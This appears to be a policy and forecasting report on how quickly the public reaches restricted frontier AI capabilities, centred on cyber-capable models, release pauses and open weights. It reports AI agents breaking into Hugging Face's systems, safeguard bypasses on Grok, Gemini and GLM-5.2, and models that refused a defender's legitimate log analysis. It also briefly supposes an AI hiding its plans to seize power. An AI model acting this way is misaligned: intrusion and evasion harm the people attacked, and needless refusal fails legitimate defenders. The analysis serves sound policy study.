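| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases a year by each competing developer | Releases a year by each developer if the two maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 |
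| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

If safety tests raised the cost from 0.6% to 4%, the developer would still release models, but the interval between releases would grow from three months to eight. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, government pressure and any concern about harm, which can outweigh the lost sales, as they did when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. It does explain why a company that withholds a good general-purpose model loses more sales when its rivals keep releasing theirs.

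Publishing the weights can also cost the developer revenue, because other companies can then sell the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that the cheapest outside host typically charged 73% less than the developer. Outside hosts received most of the marketplace's revenue from open-weight models.

Companies publish anyway because they want users and investors. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese developers need to appear to be keeping up with the frontier to raise money and win adoption. A company with few paying customers gives up little by publishing, but it has more to lose if publishing brings in customers. Alibaba's decision to keep a model closed fits this reasoning, although one case isn't enough to confirm it.

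A frontier version keeps only about 4% of its early revenue share after a year, so a developer can sell a model exclusively for several months and then publish the weights without losing many sales. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to publish the weights late rather than never, unless doing so would help a rival build its next model.

### The cost of training and limits on chips

Many open-weight developers could stop at once, without any law, if they can't recover the cost of training. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a frontier training run at $100 million to $1 billion. To earn that back, a model would have to reach annualized revenue of roughly $300 million to $3 billion within a month of its launch. A developer will struggle to do that if customers can buy the same model elsewhere for a quarter of the price, so someone else has to pay for the training.

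In May 2026, Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble first, perhaps before the end of the year. He thought the effects would show in their models three to nine months later, so the strong releases of autumn 2026 are consistent with his forecast. He also expected new sources of funding, because governments and companies don't want to depend on a few private suppliers. Nvidia has its own reason to publish models, since it sells the chips that run them.

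Limits on chips reduce the compute a developer can buy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China while seeking to cooperate with China on safety. A developer with less compute than was first needed to reach a given level has to wait until better methods make up the difference. The length of the wait depends on how fast the compute needed for that level falls. A reasonable central estimate is tenfold a year, and a cautious one is threefold.

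| Follower's compute, relative to what the level first required | Wait if the requirement falls tenfold a year | Wait if it falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 months | 8 months |
| A tenth | 12 months | 25 months |
| A hundredth | 24 months | 50 months |

Chip limits can therefore delay followers by years, but only if they leave followers with a small fraction of the leaders' compute. By 2026, open-weight models trailed by well under a year on most measures, so either the limits had not cut followers' compute that far or followers had found ways around the shortage. If American spending keeps growing faster than Chinese spending, Chinese developers will move down the table, and each new level will take them longer.

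These limits mainly affect the open-weight route. Subscribers to American services would notice no difference, unless the limits also applied to American companies.

### Action against distillation

Developers can make distillation harder by closing fraudulent accounts, blocking requests that look like attempts to collect training data, or keeping a model off the market. These measures slow rivals, but ordinary customers keep their access as long as the developer still sells the model.

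Lambert doubts that new rules on distillation would determine how far open models trail. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) disagrees and thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation much harder. So far, the evidence supports Lambert. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks in November 2026, although Anthropic's filters had kept most examples of that skill from its rivals. Even stopping distillation entirely would probably add less than a year to the wait.

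### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Developers can also slow down by choice. On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out several steps that Anthropic had taken, and they affect the public in different ways:

| Step | How long | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic has improved its filters against misuse | The public's best Claude model |
| Later start to pretraining the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's own frontier |
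| No use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days for each model, as an experiment | Anthropic's future progress |

The pause on releases keeps the public at its present level while Anthropic's internal models can keep improving, so it widens the gap. According to Johnson, Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic set no end date for the pause. When it earlier decided to withhold Mythos Preview, it took 63 days to offer the public a model of the same class, which suggests this pause is more likely to last months than years.

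The training delay has the opposite effect, because it slows the frontier itself. Suppose an open-weight developer normally reaches each level six months after Anthropic. If Anthropic starts six weeks late and the other developer keeps to its schedule, the lag falls to four and a half months, but the public gets the level no sooner. If the other developer relies on Anthropic's methods or answers, it slows down too, and the public waits longer. So a shorter lag after a pause doesn't prove that the public is reaching each level sooner.

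A pause by one company can delay the public only until another company releases a model at the same level. Amodei wrote, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Investors did not seem to expect much damage from the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although a single day's price is weak evidence.

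The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities at the frontier by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The project thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

Waiting periods caused longer delays in the same model. If developers kept to a 14-day wait throughout, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate the arrival of superintelligence,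 and found delays of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All these figures come from a speculative model of a future in which AI does most of the research, so this explanation is more reliable than the number of days.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much AI development needs to slow down. Amodei calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate such an agreement.

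Many people inside the companies also doubt that a developer can slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow all frontier AI development.

### Should governments limit open weights more tightly?

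The main argument for tighter limits is that a mistake cannot be undone. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, point out that a developer cannot make people who have downloaded its weights install a fix. Once one person has removed the safeguards, anyone can copy the altered model.

Tests by the nonprofit SaferAI show how much safeguards matter. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

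Opponents reply that people can get around the safeguards on closed models too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to do so with xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the developers can at least repair those safeguards. Open weights also help with defense against cyberattacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, and a hospital or a government can run a downloaded model without sending its data to a foreign company. The largest models also need so much hardware that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups, as Tse and colleagues note.

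Some proposals fall between full release and no release. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish more of a model as they produce better evidence that it is safe. Tse and colleagues want warning levels to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer loses most of its control over an open-weight model on the day of release. Z.ai helped write this proposal, although it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did, but this removed only a small part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill.

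The case for limits is strongest for models that could help someone cause a disaster, but it depends on whom the limits cover. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States had banned only its own companies from publishing weights, the best model the public could download would have been the same. A limit that China also adopted would make a difference, but Xi Jinping has publicly backed open weights, and the two governments have so far agreed on little more than a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

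## What is gained and lost while the public waits?

A restriction can be worthwhile even if the public later gets an equally strong model, as long as people use the delay to protect themselves. Companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws before any open-weight model had similar skills. But volunteers could not fix the flaws in free software nearly as fast as the model found them, and many defenders had no access at all. By the end of October 2026, open-weight models had not caused the disaster some people feared, although nobody can tell how much of that was due to the delay.

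### Time to adapt

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will have a dangerous ability, and ends when that ability is widely available. Toner thinks trying to stop the spread permanently would fail, because a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper and governments would have to watch more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

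Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new model private for a while, delaying public access, and better forecasts can start it earlier. If people foresee an ability six months before any model has it, and the public gets it seven months after the first model does, they have 13 months to prepare. Many of the preparations Toner suggests, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, don't involve AI. She warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, and she doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

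Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe where such preparations can help. They divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer builds a dangerous ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two steps and adaptation on the other three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can hide staff contact details (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

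Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to give society time for this work. But time alone may not be enough. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers.

### Who has to wait?

Commey's model of release policies calculates separately how long each group waits for a substitute for a restricted model. A well-funded attacker may get one by stealing the model, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign model, while a hospital or a volunteer programmer often can't. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of *λ* per year, its average wait is 1/*λ* years, and its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). An immediate release would raise the group's chance of having the ability at that point by the same amount, because everyone would get it at once.

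In this invented example, determined attackers find a substitute twice as fast as ordinary defenders, and opportunistic attackers never find one:

| Group | Average wait under restriction | Chance of a substitute within six months | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined attackers | 6 months | 63% | 37 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 12 months | 39% | 61 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | No end | 0% | 100 points |

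Restriction gives determined attackers better access than defenders whenever they find substitutes faster, as they do here. It may still be the better policy, because a release also equips the opportunists. Leaving aside ordinary benefits such as research, withholding is better at the six-month mark if

0.37*S* + *O* + *I* > 0.61*D*,

where *S* and *O* are the harm that determined and opportunistic attackers would do with the model, *D* is the harm that defenders would prevent with it, and *I* is the cost of being unable to recall it. If *S* equals *D* and *I* is zero, withholding is better when opportunists would do more than 24% as much harm as determined attackers. Once all determined attackers have a substitute, the first term disappears, and the case for withholding rests on opportunists and irreversibility.

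A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did. They get a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need 1/*μ* years on average and the release comes after *τ* years, the chance of that is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

For a release after six months, this gives:

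| Average time defenders need | Attackers need 12 months on average | Attackers need 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 96% | 87% |
| 3 months | 73% | 49% |
| 12 months | 32% | 18% |

Even a long wait does little to help slow defenders against fast attackers. In the bottom right case, defenders would have only a 20% chance of finishing in time even if the developer never released the model. Very short waits also do little. Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders who need three months on average would have had a 14% chance of finishing in that time, even against attackers who need a year.

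Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent restriction was best in 18%, giving defenders access first in 31%, and releasing the weights immediately in the rest, usually with safeguards. But the share for permanent restriction varied from 8% to 32% when the ranges of the assumptions were narrowed or widened. Nobody has measured how long real attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, so Commey's model is more useful for showing what a decision depends on than for choosing a policy.

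### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found over ten thousand serious flaws in their software in the project's first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Some partners fixed flaws quickly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

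Free software maintained by volunteers did much worse. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws as serious. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a wider count of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes.

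In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic explained that maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that some patches appear without an announcement, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably excludes flaws not yet patched.

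Finding flaws was therefore no longer the main difficulty, and giving more people the restricted model might have lengthened the queue. Some of the progress didn't depend on that model. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

A patch protects people only once they install it, and until then it can show attackers where the flaw is. In the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 used such patches to build a web page that copied a file from any visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. The model had 48 hours for each Firefox version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000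 on computing.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build attacks from software patches. It produced eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, even though the Windows source code isn't public. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but an attack can take just two days to build.

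### The disclosures of October 2026

The worst disclosures of the year came in October, when security researchers revealed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Silcock (2026) explains in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that the security companies Calif and Wiz had both found the flaws with closed frontier models. Calif was working under an OpenAI programme for defenders.

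PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an audit in 2024 but made little use of the warning. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that they could not agree on a fix and knew of no way to exploit the flaw. The AI-assisted review in August 2026 gave them a reason to hurry, and they prepared patches for release on 22 October.

News of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready, and the developers brought the release forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Someone had tried to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Even so, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Some critics thought the published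 exploits relied on unrealistic assumptions about how websites are set up.

A flaw in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and manage code, came to light the same month. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it had the highest possible severity rating and affected 12 years of releases. Arghire's *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (2026) reports that attackers had begun exploiting an earlier GitLab flaw in September, within a day of its disclosure.

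These cases are poor evidence about open-weight models, because the PHP researchers used closed ones. They do show that defenders with strong models can find old flaws before most attackers do, and that a leak of a few hours can remove much of that advantage.

### A defender whose models refused

Safeguards can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. They first tried commercial providers' frontier models, but according to Commey, these refused because the records contained real attack commands, which their safeguards treated as signs of misuse. Hugging Face finished the work with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also avoided sharing the evidence with outside companies.

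The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, and that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this claim overstated. We can't tell from a single incident how often this happens, and Hugging Face did not say which models refused or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. The case also doesn't require publishing every model. Commey suggests that a provider could set up an emergency mode for responders it has already identified, or that a hospital or power company could keep a vetted model on its own computers.

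### Would an open Mythos in April have been "fine"?

Shortly before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he believed had reached the dangerous level. More than a month after its release, there was little public sign of harm.

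Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considered two warnings exaggerated. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert found the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, although he thought the chaos had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products.

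After the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the right web page.

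The calm after GLM-5.3's release counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what an open Mythos would have done in April. By August, Mozilla and others had spent months fixing flaws that attackers could have found with it in the spring. Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing with giving defenders this head start. But the many unpatched flaws in free software suggest that the head start can't be the only reason for the calm. Attackers may also need time to adopt a new tool. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). At the end of October, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* (2026) that there had been no major damage because security testers had carried out most of the important recent hacks, but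 he called this "borrowed time".

The dispute is partly about how much harm people should accept. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, but thinks society can respond to this danger as it appears. Waiting for visible harm would be foolish if an AI were planning to seize power, because it would hide until it was ready. Toner sets a similar limit on her own argument.

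### The cost to everyone else

Defenders outside the chosen group lose most directly. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation, so a better model adds less for attackers than for defenders. Defenders also outnumber attackers and can check their software before releasing it. He wants strong closed models to be widely available, with monitoring to catch abuse. His argument depends on defenders acting quickly, which the maintainers of free software often could not do in 2026.

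Restriction also holds back people whose work has nothing to do with security. Their loss is the difference between the restricted model and the best one they can use. If that difference would make a laboratory 10% more productive, the laboratory loses about three weeks of work during a seven-month wait, and a thousand such laboratories lose 58 years of work in total. Releasing the model with filters, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, avoids most of this loss, but not in fields such as virology. Bernardi and colleagues point out that keeping knowledge of viruses out of a model, which may hinder terrorists, also hinders scientists who fight disease.

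The developer keeps its subscription revenue and keeps its customers dependent on it, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Commey therefore considers a company's preference a poor guide to the public interest. The same is true of a company that publishes weights to undercut a rival while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

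Governments can gain power from restrictions too. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that access restrictions deserve scrutiny if a government can also use them as political leverage over companies, and cites the export-control order of June 2026. Commey's proposal would make such misuse harder to hide. Under it, a developer that gives defenders a model first would tie the restriction to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, and review it whenever a comparable foreign model appeared or the promised protection failed to arrive.

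## How have forecasts of the catch-up fared, and how should a new one be made?

Forecasters who expected the public to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview were mostly right, though some expected it later than it happened. The only dated prediction that open-weight models would catch up with the frontier itself was wrong. Betting markets on "the release of Mythos" resolved in opposite ways on the same event, because one went by the model's class and another by its name. For Claude Mythos 5.2, restricted since November 2026, a rough calculation gives a 38% chance that a downloadable model will match its hacking skill by June 2027, and a 90% chance by December 2029.

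### Forecasts of level access

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted by Lambert). This forecast of level access looks right. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* found that within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was essentially tied with Mythos Preview on every comparable cyber test. Lambert thinks the open-weight GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold in August. But Anthropic gave no deadline, test or form of access, so almost nothing could have proved the forecast wrong.

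On 13 April, Sempere (2026) reported that forecasters at Sentinel, a group that forecasts global catastrophes, on average expected an open-source model at the Mythos level on 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. The average was 41 days too late if Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first such model, and three to four months too late if GLM-5.3 was. Either is a good result for a forecast made six days after the announcement, although a two-year range would have covered most outcomes.

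Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by March 2027. It expected the trend to reach that level unless China ran short of chips. A reader asked whether the forecasters had become more pessimistic. They may not have, because the December date was a central estimate, with much of the probability after it. The questions also differ, since a Chinese model need not be open-weight. Kimi K3 later scored about 157, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, described as exactly on the Chinese trend line.

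Two executives made looser forecasts in June. Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have* (2026) reports that Musk said a Chinese model in the class of Claude Fable 5 would "probably" arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". Tang was right by Raschka's measure, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the newer Fable 5.1 in November, though Moonshot made that model, not Z.ai.

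The most detailed question was Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* (2026), where people bet play money on the month in which the general public would get one. The answer was June, when Anthropic released Fable 5.

| Month of release | Probability on 19 April | Probability on 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| April or May | 17% | 6% |
| June | 32% | 20% |
| July to October | 38% | 37% |
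| November or later | 14% | 37% |

The market's forecast got worse as the event came nearer, perhaps because a month had passed without a release. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Across the market's eight options, the April forecast scores 0.54 and the May forecast 0.81. Giving every option the same chance would have scored 0.88, only slightly worse than the May forecast.

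### Forecasts of frontier access

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, plotted how far open-weight models trailed the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight trend line reached zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had not led the Intelligence Index at its launch either.

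Dborin doubted the headline. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. The flat trend came closer than the falling one to the actual lag of three months.

The extrapolation turned a forecast of level access into a forecast of frontier access. Open-weight models had been reaching old levels after shorter and shorter lags, and extending that trend in a straight line implied that they would soon have the newest level too. Extended further, the line would fall below zero and put open-weight models in the lead in 2027. Copying a leader's methods can shorten a lag, but it can't by itself put the follower ahead.

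Lambert distinguished the two in his mid-2026 bets for Interconnects, expecting open-weight developers to keep pace on well-established benchmarks but not in every area. Both bets have held so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly topped the Intelligence Index but could not match GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy cyber range. Lambert also expected American closed developers to draw clearly ahead, partly by training on how customers use their products, but the benchmarks don't show that yet. His bet that the United States would regain ground in the adoption of open models doesn't start until early 2027. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can score his calibration.

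FutureSearch (2026) shows how to ask about frontier access properly. It asks whether an open-weight model will be the single top-ranked model on a major leaderboard for at least 25% of days in 2027 (92 days). An open-weight model would not have to lead every day, but a brief lead after one strong release would not be enough.

### One launch, opposite answers

On 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, and Axios both described Fable 5 by its Mythos-like level. Whether "Mythos" had come out depended on where one had bet:

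| Question | What counted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: release of Claude Mythos by 9 June | A public model named Mythos, or one Anthropic calls "Mythos-class" | Yes |
| Kalshi: release of Mythos before 15 June | A public model named Mythos | No |
| Manifold: release of Claude Fable by 17 June | A public model named Claude Fable | Yes |

The Polymarket rule comes from Struct, which tracks the site's markets, and Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* records the result. An earlier, narrower Polymarket rule, also on Struct, required the name Claude Mythos or confirmation that the model was the one in an earlier leak, so people could have disputed whether Fable 5 qualified. Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026) avoided this problem by using the name observers had already spotted in model listings.

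Kalshi's traders predicted the event well but still lost. Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* (2026) reports that the price of a release before 1 August fell from 92% to 10% on the day of the launch, and that some traders accused the market of enforcing its rules arbitrarily. But the 92% price had been hard to justify, because a month earlier Manifold's *What will "Mythos-class" model be called?* had put the chance of the name Mythos at 77%, and a public release under that name can't be more likely than the name itself. The traders had treated a release at Mythos's level as if it were a release under the name Mythos, which is a different mistake from confusing level access with frontier access.

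The same thing happened in September, when Fable 5.1 settled Kalshi's question on the next Mythos-class model as Yes but left the question on Mythos itself open (Hari 2026, *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*). Hari put the chance of a Yes on the Mythos question by the end of the year at 21%, multiplying an 85% chance of a new model by a one-in-four chance that the public version would carry the name. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations too, and paused general releases of new frontier models, so by December the chance was much lower.

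The deadline in a forecast can matter as much as the name in it. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) shows a price of 41% on 24 June, during the government's suspension of the model. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, one day after the deadline.

Manifold's coding question could also have resolved differently. It required a model to match Mythos Preview on three of five benchmarks, with scores on the official leaderboards, but made an exception for a successor from Anthropic that was at least as capable. Fable 5 met the exception on the day it came out. Without that clause, the answer would have depended on when independent scores appeared. One of the five targets, Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, was also dubious. Point Estimate notes that OpenAI had found flaws in at least 16.4% of that test's problems. A model that solved only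 the valid problems might never reach the target.

### A forecast for Claude Mythos 5.2

Fable 5.2 already gives the public the general ability of Mythos 5.2 but not its hacking skill, so a useful forecast has to name that skill:

- **Level:** the hacking skill of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.
- **Measure:** the average number of steps completed on a cyber range of the UK AI Security Institute, with the same attempts and token budget for both models.
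- **Form of access:** weights that anyone can download.
- **Deadlines:** 9 June 2027, 9 December 2027 and 9 December 2029, which are 6, 12 and 36 months after 9 December 2026.

Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, so the deadlines allow lags of 7, 13 and 37 months.

A new forecast starts from past lags, which were four to seven months in cyber ability, about seven months by Epoch AI's average ECI gap, and eight to ten months on the private tests in *How far behind are open models?* Taking eight months as the typical lag makes some allowance for levels that no open-weight model has matched yet.

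The forecaster also has to judge whether the restricted model is unusually far ahead. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on Epoch AI's cyber index suggested that public models would take much longer to catch up than they did on network attacks. Point Estimate pooled other cyber tests and put the lead at less than one month, which fits the outcome better. This calculation therefore adds no extra time for an exceptional jump.

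If *m* is the typical lag and *s* its spread, the chance that the lag is at most *T* months is

P(lag ≤ *T*) = Φ(ln(*T*/*m*) / *s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *m* = 8 and *s* = 0.5, about two thirds of lags fall between 5 and 13 months. The formula gives 39% for 7 months, 83% for 13 and almost 100% for 37.

The last figure is too high because it treats eventual release as nearly certain. A single Chinese rule could stop most of the leading open-weight developers from releasing their models, since most of them are Chinese. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes scenarios in which Beijing licenses models according to their cyber abilities, or has developers share the strongest ones with ministries and large companies first. Such a rule would affect this forecast only if it took effect before the weights were released. The assumed chance that it does so and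 remains in force past the deadline is 3%, 6% and 10% for the three dates.

An affordable open-weight equal will probably take longer to arrive than the first one. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $0.32. Suppose the first open-weight equal costs as much as Kimi K3 did, and "affordable" means as cheap as GLM-5.2 was. If prices fall by a factor of 4.6 a year, an affordable equal would follow about eight months after the first, doubling the typical lag to 16 months.

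The third route is a safeguarded release in which a large American developer lets any paying customer do the work that filters now block. No such developer had done this in the eight months since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It becomes more likely once people can download an equally capable model, because the filters then protect less.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recent lag in cyber ability | 4 to 7 months | Measured |
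| Typical lag after adjustment | 8 months | Illustration |
| Spread of lags, *s* | 0.5 | Illustration |
| Chance of a common legal barrier | 3%, 6%, 10% | Illustration |
| Cost per task of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 | $0.94, $0.32 | Measured |
| First equal costs as much as Kimi K3 | $0.94 | Illustration |
| Yearly fall in open-weight prices | 4.6× | Measured on science and mathematics tests |
| Chance that a developer lifts its filters | 5%, 15%, 50% | Illustration |

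These inputs give the following chances:

| How the public gets the skill | 6 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded release that allows the blocked work | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Open-weight equal | 38% | 78% | 90% |
| Affordable open-weight equal | 5% | 32% | 86% |

The 6-month forecast depends mostly on the typical lag. The chance that an open-weight model matches the restricted one within 6 months rises to 60% if the lag is 6 months and falls to 23% if it is 10 months. The chance of a match within 36 months stays at 90% in both cases, but drops to 70% if the chance of a lasting legal barrier is 30%.

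If the frontier continues to advance at Epoch AI's trend rate of 14 ECI points a year, the best closed model in December 2027 will be about 15 points above Mythos 5.2, so none of these figures is a forecast of access to the frontier.

### Small changes that would reverse the answer

Replacing "download" with "use" and dropping "hacking" would settle the question immediately, since anyone can pay for Fable 5.2. Requiring the model to be named Mythos would make the answer depend on Anthropic's marketing.

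The choice of measure matters just as much. After Kimi K3's single success on the cyber range The Last Ones, a question about whether an open-weight model could complete the range would have resolved as Yes, but a question about whether one could do so as often as Mythos Preview would have resolved as No.

A fixed threshold can also change in meaning. Fable 5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in mid-2026, but the newer Fable 5.1 scored only 53 in October, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. A bet that an open-weight model would reach 60 would have become much harder to win without any model getting worse. Cost limits have the same problem. Artificial Analysis has put GLM-5.2 at both $0.32 and $0.47 per task, so whether it meets a $0.40 limit depends on which figure the forecast uses.
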